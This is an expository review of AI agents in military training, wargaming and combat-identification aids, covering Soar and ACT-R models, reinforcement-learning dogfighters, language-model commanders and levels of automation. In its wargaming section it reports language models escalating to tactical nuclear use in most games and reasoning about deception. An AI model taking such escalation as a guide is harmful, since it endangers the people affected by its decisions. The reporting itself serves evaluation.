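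On the first two days, the TacAir-Soar aircraft shot down more enemies than the trainees did. Nielsen and colleagues were pleased that this showed the program's flexibility but recognised that it was bad for the exercise. When the escorts failed, the simulated pilots had to abandon their bombing missions and fight their way through. If the aircraft attacking the air defences did not get through, ground fire was likely to destroy the strike that followed. By the third day the trainees were scoring about as well as the program, and by the end of the week the simulated aircraft almost always reached their targets.

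The trainees' improvement is encouraging, but RoadRunner cannot show how much of it came from flying with TacAir-Soar, because no other group spent the week with people in its place. The account's lead author was also president of Soar Technology, the company set up to bring TacAir-Soar into military use.

In the same exercise, a pilot who had lost his flight leader joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and flew with it for some distance until an exercise controller corrected him. Nielsen and colleagues take this as evidence that the program was hard to tell from a person. It is slight evidence, since the pilot was confused and saw only the outside of an aircraft flying a sensible course. How human TacAir-Soar's flying looked also depended partly on how closely people watched, since the laboratory's detailed displays revealed jerky corrections that less careful observers had missed.

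Experts who reviewed the runs wanted to know how the simulated pilots interpreted the situation, which a list of raw inputs did not show. The developers therefore built a display that showed each pilot's interpretation next to its decisions. Reviewers can use it to tell whether a pilot misread the situation or read it correctly and chose badly, which is difficult to determine from flight paths alone.

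### From opponents to wingmen

The U.S. Army's helicopter simulators were so expensive that experiments often used only one, although army helicopters fly at least in pairs. *An Intelligent Synthetic Wingman for Army Rotary Wing Aircraft* (Jones, Wallace and Wessling, 2004) describes Helo-Soar, a Soar program meant to fly the second helicopter and take spoken orders from the human leader.

A wingman has to take part in the attack while staying with its leader. A simple hierarchy handles these two goals badly, because the same small task, such as moving to a new position, may serve both. Helo-Soar keeps its goals in working memory as a network, in which one task can belong to several larger goals. Soar selects one Soar operator at a time, but it can choose one that serves the attack, then one that keeps formation, then one that answers the radio. When the situation changes, Soar automatically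 removes the goals that no longer apply, as it does with outdated conclusions about a contact.

Helo-Soar also ran separately from the simulator, whereas earlier agents had run in lockstep with it. This let the program keep processing while the simulator waited for data, but lockstep had given designers some control over how fast an agent reacted. Designers who need human-like reaction times would have to restore that control another way. The three developers, who worked for Soar Technology, explain how the parts fit together but report no trials with pilots, so their account doesn't show how good a wingman Helo-Soar was.

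The company, now called SoarTech, sells a descendant of TacAir-Soar for simulations and games. In its brochure for *AITeamMATE*, SoarTech claims that the product's models generate new behaviour from instruction, reward and simulated play against themselves, and that imitating human decision-making makes them more trustworthy and less prone to bias. The brochure gives no test results to support these claims. The claim about bias is doubtful because rules taken from experts can carry over the experts' biases.

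### A teammate that can forget

Drone crews are a stricter test of a simulated colleague, because each member depends on the others for information. Researchers working with the U.S. Air Force used ACT-R to build a synthetic teammate that acts as the pilot in a three-member crew. The human members plan the route and photograph targets, and the crew communicates by typed messages. The pilot needs to know, for example, the height and speed limits at the next target, and has to ask if nobody tells it.

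The designers wanted the program to do more than sound believable on the radio, so it has parts for understanding and producing language, managing a conversation, assessing the situation and operating the aircraft. Because it runs in ACT-R, it can forget a message or take time to recall one. Part of a crew member's job is to notice when a colleague has lost track of something and repeat it, which trainees couldn't practise with a teammate that had perfect memory.

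The synthetic teammate is meant to save a human role-player's time. Crews that included it had overall mission scores no lower than those of all-human crews, and the people working with it performed no worse.

Teamwork was less satisfactory. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared crews whose pilot was the synthetic teammate, an ordinary participant or a trained experimenter. The crews' messages showed that the synthetic teammate was passive and that its crews settled into a rigid pattern of communication. Crews with an experimenter as pilot were neither rigid nor erratic, and they performed best. The pilot's habits also gradually changed how the other two communicated, so trainees who practise with a passive colleague may become more passive themselves, even if their crew's mission score equals that of other crews.

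Part of the difficulty is how people treat a teammate they believe is a program. Cooke and Myers (2013), in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, report an experiment in which the third crew member was always human, but some crews believed it was a program. In their preliminary observations, people tended to ignore the supposed program and wrote to it tersely. Better software alone will not solve this. A trainer could avoid telling trainees which colleagues are simulated, but that works only as long as the program can pass for a human.

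### Agents that learn to win

TacAir-Soar's developers wrote its tactics by hand, and the synthetic teammate's designers took much of its structure from psychology. Since about 2020, the most prominent air-combat programs have learned their tactics through deep reinforcement learning. A neural network flies an enormous number of simulated fights, and training gradually makes it more likely to repeat the actions that earned reward.

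In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s against each other using only guns. The winning program, from Heron Systems, then won all five fights against an experienced U.S. Air Force F-16 pilot. The program had two advantages a real pilot would lack. It received exact information about its opponent's position, and it readily attacked head-on, which pilots avoid in training because the aircraft may collide.

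Learned agents moved from simulators to real aircraft within a few years. They first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 for testing flight software, in December 2022. In September 2023 an agent flew it in close-range combat manoeuvres against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over, but DARPA and the Air Force did not publish a score. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested an agent in a Gripen E fighter at longer ranges, including against a real Gripen with a pilot. These tests were well short of combat, because the fights were arranged and people on board supervised the agents, but they show that learned tactics can work with real sensors in real flight.

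An agent that wins simulated air combat may not be a good training opponent. Reinforcement learning finds whatever wins in the simulator, including manoeuvres that no enemy pilot would risk and that work only with perfect information. A trainee who loses to such an agent may learn to defend against attacks that real enemies would not make. Jones and Laird described a mild form of this problem in 1997, warning that a program might be "too good" at decisions that people make slowly. RoadRunner shows that the problem can occur even on the trainee's own side.

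Designers can make a learned agent behave more like a human opponent by delaying and blurring the information it receives, forbidding some manoeuvres, or rewarding it for resembling recordings of real pilots as well as for winning. Imitation needs many recordings, however, and an air force will have few that show enemy pilots. For a particular opponent, it may have only intelligence reports about tactics, which are much easier to turn into written rules than into a reward.

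The two methods can also work together. Written rules could choose a tactic that fits the enemy's doctrine and rule out actions the enemy would not take, while a learned component flies the aircraft. Soar already lets a written prohibition override a learned preference, and SoarTech says it plans to combine its architecture with deep reinforcement learning.

### Language models as commanders

A wargame is an exercise in which players make decisions for the sides in an imagined conflict. Players at the higher levels of command spend much of their time interpreting reports, arguing and writing orders. TacAir-Soar's templates could not do this, but a language model can, without anybody writing rules for the scenario. It can also play the same crisis hundreds of times for much less than it costs to assemble officers.

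Max Lamparth and colleagues compared such models with people in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They asked 214 national security experts, working in teams, to respond to a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had OpenAI models play the same teams. The models and the experts agreed considerably on the general response, but differed significantly in the specific actions they chose and in how much violence they took their instructions to call for. The size and direction of the differences depended on the model, and on whether it decided for the whole team at once or first simulated a discussion among the players.

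In the simulated discussions, the imaginary team members agreed with each other far too readily, whereas a real staff has to deal with rivalry and dissent. Changing the players' backgrounds made no significant difference, even when the researchers described all the players as pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths. Trainers could not have relied on these models to simulate both cautious and reckless enemy commanders. RPD-Soar, by contrast, was designed to represent different commanders.

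These models are now old. Newer ones may follow such descriptions better, but they do not necessarily behave more like human leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models reasoned at length about deception and their opponents' beliefs. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to give in.

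Real leaders have been through several nuclear crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, so the result ought to worry anyone who treats a model's choices as a forecast. But Payne had no human players for comparison, and people take risks in games that they would not take in life. To separate the effect of the game from the effect of the model, researchers would need to have experts play the same scenario under the same rules, as Lamparth and colleagues did.

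Language models can still be useful in wargame roles where nobody treats their choices as predictions. They can draft the enemy's messages, play junior staff or suggest moves that the human players have overlooked. A human umpire should decide which of the models' actions take effect, because one implausible early decision could turn the rest of the game into practice for a crisis that would never happen.

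### Matching the agent to the lesson

A trainer choosing among these agents should first consider what the trainee is supposed to learn, and then which unrealistic behaviours would interfere with learning it. An agent that doesn't think like a human may be acceptable as an enemy, but as a teammate it could ruin the trainee's practice at noticing when a colleague is overloaded.

| What the trainee is practising | Agent to try first | What to check before using it |
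|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy with a known doctrine | Written rules | Do experts on that enemy recognise the tactics, and can trainees find a trick that always wins? |
| Working with a fallible colleague | A model with human limits, such as one in ACT-R | Does it ask for and volunteer information as a good colleague would? |
| Surviving against the strongest possible opponent | A learned agent | Does it win with information and manoeuvres that a real enemy would have? |
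| Responding to an unfamiliar crisis | A language model under a human umpire | Do its choices resemble those of expert teams, and do they change when its instructions do? |

The work of keeping the agent up to date may change the choice of agent. When an enemy adopts a new missile, someone has to revise the written rules, but can identify the ones that changed. A learned agent may need a lot of new practice in an updated simulator, and the trainer then has to recheck all of its behaviour. A language model may need only a new paragraph of instructions, but the trainer cannot assume that it will follow them.

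The decisive test of any training agent is how well trainees later perform with people. Half of the crews could train with simulated colleagues and opponents, and the other half with human ones. Both groups would then fly the same missions with and against people they had not met before. If the simulator-trained crews did as well as the others, the trainer could use the agent with some confidence, even if every trainee had recognised it as a program.

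## Building a decision aid from an operator model

Turning an operator model into a decision aid takes more than connecting it to real sensors. In a training exercise, a simulated watch officer gets its data from a simulator, which holds the exact position and identity of every aircraft. Aboard a ship, the same program would have to work from radar tracks, transponder replies and intelligence reports, some of which would be late, wrong or about a different aircraft. The crew could not look up the right answer, so they would need to know how far to trust the program's answer.

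### What has to change

*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) lists four problems that a decision aid must handle. Evidence may be imprecise, it may be unclear which aircraft the evidence belongs to, sources may conflict, and the object may be of a type missing from the list of possibilities.

Designers can easily overlook the question of which aircraft the evidence belongs to. Suppose an enemy aircraft and an airliner pass so close together that the radar cannot tell which is which when they separate. Farrell's method then gives both tracks the same mixed identification until new evidence arrives. If that evidence shows that one of them is the airliner, the method identifies the other as the enemy. This could save the crew time, but if the first identification is wrong, the method labels the real airliner as the enemy, though no sensor has examined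 it. The aid should therefore tell the crew when it has identified an aircraft by elimination.

A Soar model would need extra conditions in its rules to handle such a crossing. In the earlier aircraft example, a rule prohibits reporting the contact as a threat if its transponder has given a valid friendly reply. In a decision aid, that rule should also check that the reply arrived after the track last came close to another track.

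An aid also needs calibrated confidence, meaning about nine in ten of the contacts it calls "90% likely to be hostile" are hostile. A simulated officer doesn't need this because it only has to pick an action, and Soar's numeric preferences can rank the options without being probabilities.

Careless ways of combining evidence can produce false certainty. Farrell illustrates this with a well-known puzzle about a patient with headaches who sees two doctors:

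```
First doctor:    migraine 99%,   stroke 1%
Second doctor:   allergies 99%,  stroke 1%

Both say stroke:           0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001
The doctors disagree:      1 − 0.0001  = 0.9999

Discard the disagreement:  stroke = 0.0001 / 0.0001 = 100%
Keep the disagreement:     stroke = 0.01%, none of these = 99.99%
```

The usual methods discard the disagreement between the two doctors and rescale what is left, so a diagnosis that both thought very unlikely comes out as certain. Farrell's method, the transferable belief model, keeps the disagreement and reports it as "none of these".

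The puzzle somewhat overstates the weakness of the usual methods, which reach 100% only because each doctor completely ruled out the other's diagnosis. If each had allowed it a 0.1% chance, the ordinary calculation would put stroke at about 5%. A faulty sensor would also cause disagreement, even when the true answer is on the list. Still, "none of these" is a much safer message than a confident wrong answer, as long as the operator knows to check the sensors as well.

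The developer has to decide what the aid does when its knowledge runs out. In a simulation, Soar can resolve an impasse with a random choice so that the exercise continues. An aid should alert the operator that it cannot identify the contact, and preferably indicate what information would help. Farrell's method can also fall back on a broader category, such as "fighter" instead of a particular type of fighter. Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026) take a similar approach to radar signals, using a classifier that estimates its own uncertainty and withholds unreliable predictions. Withholding predictions leaves the operator with the hardest cases, so developers should report how often an aid answers as well as how often its answers are right.

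The operator must be able to check the aid's reasons in a few seconds, so the aid should show the facts behind its advice, such as "below 10,000 feet, closing, no transponder answer, not yet called by radio". An operator who knows that somebody has just called the aircraft can then see at once that the advice is out of date.

Finally, the developer has to remove the human errors that the modeller put in on purpose. Misconceptions that experts share are harder to find, so the developer needs to compare the rules' conclusions about contacts with what those contacts turned out to be.

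### Choosing what the operator sees

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by having the aid gather evidence and leaving the conclusion to the operator. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) took this approach in the 1990s with the Tactical Scene Operator/Associate. This aid was meant to help submarine crews build the tactical picture, which shows what is around the submarine and what each contact is doing. Sheffer and Vaughan (1999), in *Application of Cognitive Modeling to Tactical Scene Generation*, explain that crews ignored quite a few of the systems on board because they had too few people to use them all.

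The developers interviewed experts and found that the experts had three main goals: to understand the situation, to respond quickly to events and to manage uncertainty. They divided these goals into smaller tasks using GOMS, which describes a job by its goals, the operations available, the methods for reaching each goal and the rules for selecting a method. They did not use Soar, though a related project modelled parts of the job in COGNET.

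The task analysis shaped the aid's list of alerts. Five kinds of alert concern what a contact might do to the submarine or its mission, such as collide with, attack or detect the submarine. Three more concern doubts about the contact's movement, its classification, or whether the measurements assigned to it all come from one object. The aid ranks the contacts automatically, but the operator can set up a different ranking.

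When the operator acknowledges a collision alert, the aid rearranges its three screens. It zooms the map to show both vessels, marks the uncertainty in the contact's position, displays the closest point of approach and brings up the relevant sonar data. It then guides the operator through these steps:

1. Compare the automatic estimates of the contact's course and speed, and work out another by hand if they look doubtful.
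2. If the submarine is deep, check the contact's classification, because only another submarine could hit it there. Near the surface, skip this step.
3. Check whether the measurements could come from two contacts instead of one on a collision course.

The aid waits for the operator before each step, so the operator has time to take in the information. The operator can look at the raw data, abandon the plan or switch to another alert at any time.

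This is a good use of a task model. The experts' knowledge determines what the operator sees and in what order, but the aid does not have to identify the contact correctly. It still has considerable influence, because a low-ranked contact may get no attention, and an operator prone to automation bias may take the absence of an alert as proof of safety. Sheffer and Vaughan also wanted people who know little about the individual sensor systems to be able to use the aid, and such users are less likely to notice when a plan omits something important.

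Sheffer and Vaughan say they used the COGNET models to measure how operators' performance differed between display formats. They planned to evaluate the aid in 1999, testing how accurate a picture it produced and whether it helped operators handle the number of contacts. Their article contains no results from that evaluation, so it supports the design much better than it supports any claim that the aid improved crews' performance.

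### Goals that an operator can follow

The operator of several unmanned aircraft cannot approve each step, so the aircraft have to make more decisions themselves. Reichel, Hochgeschwender and Voos (2008), in *OpCog*, present a method for designing these aircraft as cognitive agents. Their example is a team that searches an area for air-defence missiles. Some aircraft carry radar, which can locate a target precisely, and others carry electro-optical sensors, which can classify it. The aircraft first search separately, then form smaller groups with at least one aircraft of each kind.

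Reichel and colleagues chose cognitive agents because they expected human-like reasoning to be easier for operators to understand, experts to supply and developers to debug. They judged Soar and ACT-R unsuitable because of their complex syntax, inflexible structure, lack of tools and weak support for teams. They also considered the knowledge and staff the company already had, so another company might reasonably choose differently. TacAir-Soar's simulated pilots did work in teams, but their developers had to write the rules for teamwork.

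OpCog instead uses beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are its possible goals, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. Military experts first set the requirements, the developers turn these into beliefs and goals, and operators then explain the order in which the goals are pursued in a real mission. The developers build the agent with COGNET and its graphical tool, iGEN.

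The links between goals show why an aircraft is doing something. An aircraft may have to achieve one goal *before* it can start another, or *always* maintain one goal while it pursues another. For example, the team must stay complete while it searches the area. If it loses an aircraft, the others stop searching until they have formed a new team. An operator who sees them stop can find the reason in the diagram of goals.

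Reichel and colleagues tested the design in a simulation while an operator of unmanned aircraft watched. The team of aircraft generally carried out the mission as required, but larger scenarios were difficult to evaluate because the aircraft's combined behaviour was so complex. This is a significant weakness, since the design was chosen partly so that people could understand it. A readable diagram for each aircraft may not be enough to explain what eight of them are doing together.

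Pilots of crewed aircraft might also benefit from agent models. *Creating a Tactical Pilot's Assistant for Combat Operations in Contested Denied Environments* (Bennett, Bell and colleagues, 2017) describes three attempts to build an assistant for them. In the part led by Soar Technology, developers simulate many versions of a scenario before the mission and store how the adversary tends to respond. The assistant can then compare these expected responses with what is happening, without running slow simulations in flight. An unexpected manoeuvre could prompt the pilot to reassess the situation, much as a violated expectation does in Klein's account of expert decisions.

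This makes an operator model useful without making it the pilot's adviser, although the expectations can be no better than the simulated adversary. All three attempts produced prototypes. Bennett and colleagues describe hand-built models as brittle, and warn that aircraft systems may not show how credible their data are when an adversary interferes with them.

### A Soar program that learns to identify aircraft

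The aid at the Naval Postgraduate School was more ambitious, because the program itself had to classify aircraft as hostile or not. The U.S. Navy's research programme funded the project from October 2015 to February 2017, and Mooren's master's thesis, *Reinforcement learning applications to combat identification* (2017), was based on the project. Zhao and colleagues point out that real identification rules may be out of date, incomplete or contradictory. They wanted Soar to learn from feedback how much weight to give each rule.

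They tried this with three invented rules. Each gives a probability that a contact is hostile, and the rest of the probability goes to "non-hostile":

| Rule | The rule matches if | Hostile | Non-hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X and Y, the contact's position, are both below 10 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| 2 | Z, its altitude, is below 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Its transponder replies in mode 4, a coded military mode | 0.00001 | 0.99999 |

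Soar treats these numbers as numeric preferences and chooses the answer with the larger total. A teacher who knows the truth then gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. Soar updates the total for the answer it gave:

```
new total = old total + α × (r + γ × N − old total)
```

Here r is the reward, and N is the highest expected value among the options at Soar's next choice. The learning rate α (0.3) determines how far each result moves the total. The discount rate γ (0.9) reduces the weight of later rewards. Soar divides the change equally among the rules that contributed to the total.

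Zhao and colleagues work through a contact that matches all three rules and is not hostile. They set N to 0, so only the immediate reward counts:

```
WORKED CASE: X = 9, Y = 9, Z = 4, mode = 4

Hostile:      0.0001 + 0.2 + 0.00001 = 0.20011
Non-hostile:  0.9999 + 0.8 + 0.99999 = 2.79989

Soar answers "non-hostile", which is correct, so r = 1

Change in the total:  0.3 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 2.79989) = −0.53997
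Change for each rule: −0.53997 / 3 = −0.17999

New non-hostile values
Rule 1:  0.9999  becomes 0.8199
Rule 2:  0.8     becomes 0.6200
Rule 3:  0.99999 becomes 0.8200
```

Although Soar answered correctly, each rule's support for that answer fell by about 0.18, because the starting values and the reward are on different scales. The values began as probabilities, and three of them can add up to almost 3. Soar uses the total as its estimate of the reward, which is never more than 1 for a correct answer. The total here, 2.8, is therefore a large overestimate, and the formula moves it towards 1. A wrong answer would have lowered each value by about 0.38, so Soar still learns to prefer right answers.

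The mismatch would matter in an aid that displayed these numbers as its confidence. The value for "hostile" does not change, so the lead of "non-hostile" shrinks even though Soar answered correctly. Zhao and colleagues could have avoided this by converting the probabilities into expected rewards. Dividing the two totals by their sum gives a 93.3% chance that the contact is non-hostile and a 6.7% chance that it is hostile. The expected reward for answering "non-hostile" is 0.933 − 0.067, or about 0.87, and a correct answer would have raised it by 0.04.

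Zhao and colleagues print the two percentages in reverse order, giving the contact a 93.3% chance of being hostile. This seems to be only an error in the text, since Soar's answer matches the correct order, but the same error on a real aid's display could be disastrous.

Their sketch of how rules might work in sequence has another problem with confidence. One rule estimates where an aircraft came from, and another estimates how likely an aircraft from there is to be hostile. The sketch multiplies the probabilities along each path and takes the largest result. Suppose an aircraft is equally likely to have come from either of two airfields, and 60% of the aircraft from each are hostile. Each path gives 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, so the final estimate is 30%. The correct answer is 60%, because the probabilities of the two paths should be added.

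### What the scores measure

Zhao and colleagues tested the program on eight invented tracks. The table shows which rules match each track and what Soar answered, first without learning and then during its first learning pass:

| Track | Matching rules | Truth | Without learning | First learning pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | Hostile | Non-hostile | Hostile |
| 2 | 2 | Hostile | Non-hostile | Hostile |
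| 3 | 1 | Hostile | Non-hostile | Non-hostile |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | Non-hostile | Non-hostile | Hostile |
| 5 | 1, 3 | Non-hostile | Non-hostile | Non-hostile |
| 6 | 3 | Non-hostile | Non-hostile | Non-hostile |
| 7 | 2, 3 | Non-hostile | Non-hostile | Non-hostile |
| 8 | None | Non-hostile | Non-hostile | Non-hostile |

Accuracy was 62.5% without learning, 75% in the first pass through the tracks, 87.5% after four passes and 100% after 100. During learning, Soar chose at random 10% of the time so that it would try both answers. Zhao and colleagues switched off this random choice for the final, operational phase, as any developer of an aid should.

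The untrained program called all eight contacts non-hostile. It scored 62.5% only because five of them were, and a ship using it would have missed all three hostile aircraft. Much of the later improvement came from correcting the starting values. For example, Rule 1 initially gives a contact in its area a 0.01% chance of being hostile, but half of the tracks it matches are hostile.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes the program made. In the first learning pass, it recognised two hostile aircraft but called track 4 hostile despite its mode 4 reply. Missing an enemy or misidentifying a friend lowers accuracy by the same 12.5 percentage points, although a crew would handle the two risks very differently. A Soar rule that prohibited the answer "hostile" after a valid mode 4 reply would have prevented the mistake on track 4 without any learning.

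The simple rule "hostile unless the transponder replies in mode 4" gets seven of the eight tracks right (87.5%), which is as good as the result after four passes of training. It misses only track 8, which matches none of Soar's three rules. Zhao and colleagues do not explain how Soar reached an answer for that track. Their stated goal was to sort contacts into friendly, hostile and unknown, but they gave the program only two possible answers. "Unknown" would have been a sensible answer for track 8, because the program had no evidence about it.

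Soar scored 100% on the same eight tracks that it was trained on. Three true-or-false conditions produce only eight combinations, and the tracks cover all of them, so a list of eight memorised answers would also score 100%. The experiment therefore cannot show how well the program would handle an aircraft that was not in its training set.

Zhao and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for the improvement to 87.5% and 0.0006 for the run with 100 passes. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if learning made no difference, and the usual calculation assumes that the answers are independent. The 800 answers in the longest run are not independent, because each pass repeats the same tracks and the program's answers depend on what it learned earlier. If each track counts once, a perfect final score means three wrong answers became right. If each change were equally likely to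 be an improvement or a decline, all three would be improvements one time in eight.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They state that the rules are not real identification rules, and that it is only their opinion, which future work would have to prove, that the method could handle a large body of knowledge. Mooren also calls the scope limited, but she considers the results favourable to "a dramatic modernization of combat identification". Her conclusion goes too far, but the prototype does show that Soar can start from hand-written rules and change its answers in response to feedback, which is a reasonable first step for a small project.

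They also suggest that an aid aboard ship could learn from operators' feedback. This would be risky because crews often never find out what a distant aircraft was, so the feedback would frequently be the operator's own judgement. If operators tended to mistake one kind of airliner for a military aircraft, the aid would be rewarded for making the same mistake.

### Tests on real tracks

A convincing test would use tracks that were not used to train the program, preferably from other days and places. It should include missing replies, readings attached to the wrong aircraft, and enemies pretending to be airliners. For comparison, experienced operators, simple rules and ordinary statistical methods should identify the same tracks from the same information. The aid also has to answer in time. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense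 (AMD)*, simulated how much time an incoming threat leaves for each step of the kill chain, and the test could impose similar limits.

The proportion of hostile aircraft should be realistic too. Three of the eight invented tracks were hostile, but most aircraft near a warship in peacetime are harmless. Suppose one aircraft in 1,000 is hostile, and an aid detects 99% of hostile aircraft while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. For every 1,000 aircraft, it would raise about 11 alerts, and about ten would be false.

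A later Soar project met several of these conditions. *Demonstrating a Tactical Server Concept Leveraging Big Data, Deep Analytics, Machine Learning* (Zhao, 2019) describes a program that combined Soar's reinforcement learning with a data-mining method that finds initial rules. The program learned to recognise commercial flights from 15 measures of an aircraft's movement, such as average speed and total change of heading. Zhao trained it on 1.3 million tracks from four days in June 2016 and tested it on 340,000 tracks from the following day.

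About 98% of the test tracks were commercial, so a program that called everything commercial would have been right 98% of the time. Zhao had each method rank the tracks and then looked at the half ranked as more likely to be commercial:

| Method | Commercial flights in the top half |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.44% |
| Decision tree | 99.32% |
| Nearest neighbours | 99.32% |
| Random forest | 99.27% |
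| Soar | 99.23% |
| Naive Bayes | 99.03% |

Soar came fifth of the six methods, though their results were close. The percentages imply that about 6,700 of the test tracks were not commercial. Soar put roughly 1,300 of these in the top half, and the neural network about 950. Both did better than random ranking, which would have put half of them there. But even in Soar's bottom half, nearly 97% of the tracks were commercial, so an aid that raised an alert for every track in that half would almost always be wrong.

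Zhao argues that Soar makes up for this small disadvantage because it can easily take in new rules and keep learning in a new environment. These are good reasons to consider Soar, but a test would have to change the rules or the environment to show that they help. The data came from signals in which aircraft report their own identity and position, and a hostile pilot can switch these off or falsify them. The test included no hostile aircraft, and no human operators for comparison.

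Zhao, Kendall and Schwamm (2021), in *Design, Demonstration, and Proof of Concept Using the Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XAI)*, then applied the program to military data, using tracks that Aegis ships had recorded in RIMPAC 2020, a multinational naval exercise. They got the prototype running on this data within a few weeks and connected it to a tactical display, where it raised alerts about unusual aircraft and showed its confidence and a reason, such as low altitude and low speed. An operator can check such a reason quickly, but a helicopter also flies low and slowly. The paper gives no figures on how many alerts were correct or whether the stated confidence was calibrated.

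The program may also have been tried at sea, before or after this work. In October 2019, *Modeling Large-Scale Warfighter Cognitive Reasoning and Decision Making Using Machine Learning* (Zhao, 2019) announced that the Soar program for combat identification would be part of Trident Warrior 2020, a U.S. Navy exercise. That same month, *Modeling Large-Scale Warfighter Cognitive Reasoning and Decision-Making Using Machine Learning* (Zhao and Kendall, 2019) still listed validation in a relevant environment as future work. Zhao's list of publications, which runs to early 2025, includes later Soar work on logistics and wargames but no results from Trident Warrior. The Navy may have run the trial without publishing the results. No published Soar results compare the program with a watch team or test it against an aircraft trying to deceive it.

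## Deciding which tasks to give the machine

Function allocation means deciding which tasks go to people, which to machines and which to both. An aid that cannot yet identify aircraft reliably may still be good enough to update their tracks, or to suggest which one the crew should look at first. The best-known allocation method comes from air traffic control, where people also watch radar and have little time.

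### From a list to levels and stages

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of U.S. air traffic control, in which he and nine co-authors compared people with the machines of the day. They judged people better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering relevant facts for years, generalising from particular cases and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at acting quickly and forcefully, doing routine work, storing information briefly, calculating, and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list implies that each task should go to the person or the machine, whichever does it better.

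Parts of the list are out of date. In 1951 nobody had built a machine that could generalise from cases, but Zhao's Soar program did this when it learned to recognise commercial flights. Fitts and his co-authors expected such changes and warned that they could not foresee what engineers would build. Their advice on monitoring has lasted better. They urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor an automatic machine and take over when it fails. They also suggested having machines monitor people and stop them from making dangerous mistakes. Such a machine could stop a watch team from firing on a friendly fighter, provided the machine had identified the fighter correctly.

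The list treats each task as belonging wholly to one side. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation between the two extremes. In simplified form they are:

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
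| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and chooses whether to tell the person |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person |

For weapons, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. If the officer is busy with another aircraft and doesn't respond, the machine fires at level 6 but not at level 5.

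A single number is still too crude for a job like air defence. A system might gather all the evidence about an aircraft automatically but leave the decision to an officer. Such a system could be rated level 2 or level 8. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore proposed in 2000 that designers set a separate level for each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They advised designers to judge each proposed level first by its effect on the operator's performance, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of wrong actions.

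The submarine aid from the Applied Physics Laboratory shows why it helps to separate the stages. It is highly automated in the first two, where it gathers data and ranks contacts, but has little automation in the others, where it waits for the operator.

The stages also influence each other. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue that designers who mean to support a person's analysis often end up automating it, and that the person may then become a passive supervisor. An officer who sees only the label "hostile, 90%" still formally makes the decision, but has very little information to base it on.

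### The objection that automation changes the work

Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that the whole approach wrongly assumes a designer can move a task from the person's column to the machine's without changing the rest of the person's work. In their view, using a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected, rather than removing a human weakness.

In tracking, for example, a controller who updates each aircraft's position by hand is slow but sees every change of course. If a machine takes over the updating, the controller has to notice when it has swapped the labels of two aircraft that flew close together. This task is harder than the old one and comes up rarely, and the controller gets less practice at following tracks. A list of human and machine strengths would correctly assign the updating to the machine but would not include the new task.

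Dekker and Woods wanted designers to stop asking who does what and to ask how to make the machine a good team player. Defenders of lists that compare what people and machines do well reply that engineers still have to decide whether to build an automatic tracker, and that advice about teamwork doesn't answer that question. They also point out that people mostly automate what machines do better, which is the main pattern the lists describe.

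Both sides are partly right. A list is an easy way to find candidates for automation, as long as the designer then works out what the human operator should watch for, how they will find out that something is wrong, and how they will take the task back. The designer should also test the crew and the machine together, because a tracker that beats a controller in a separate test may still make the team perform worse.

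### Twenty-eight functions and eight methods

The Naval Postgraduate School study that divided the kill chain into 28 functions took a different approach. Johnson and colleagues asked which AI method would suit each function, and compared eight methods by answering four questions:

1. Does the function need a number, a category, a grouping or a set of rules as its output?
2. Can the method learn from the available data, which may or may not include the right answers?
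3. Must people be able to understand how the method reached its result?
4. How many input measurements are there: fewer than 10, up to 99, or more?

For each question, a method scored +1 if it suited the function well, 0 if it was usable but not ideal, and −1 if it was unsuitable. These are some of the scores for "confirm impact", the function of checking whether a weapon hit:

| Method | Output | Learning | Explainability | Inputs | Total |
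|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 4 |
| Logistic regression | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| Association | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| Linear regression | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Neural networks | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Only four of the eight methods came first for any function, and neural networks were not among them. Clustering, which groups similar data, came first for 11 functions. Association, which finds if-then patterns in data, came first for seven, and linear regression, which predicts a quantity, for six. Association and logistic regression, which estimates how likely something is to belong to a category, jointly came first for the remaining four, including classifying and identifying a contact.

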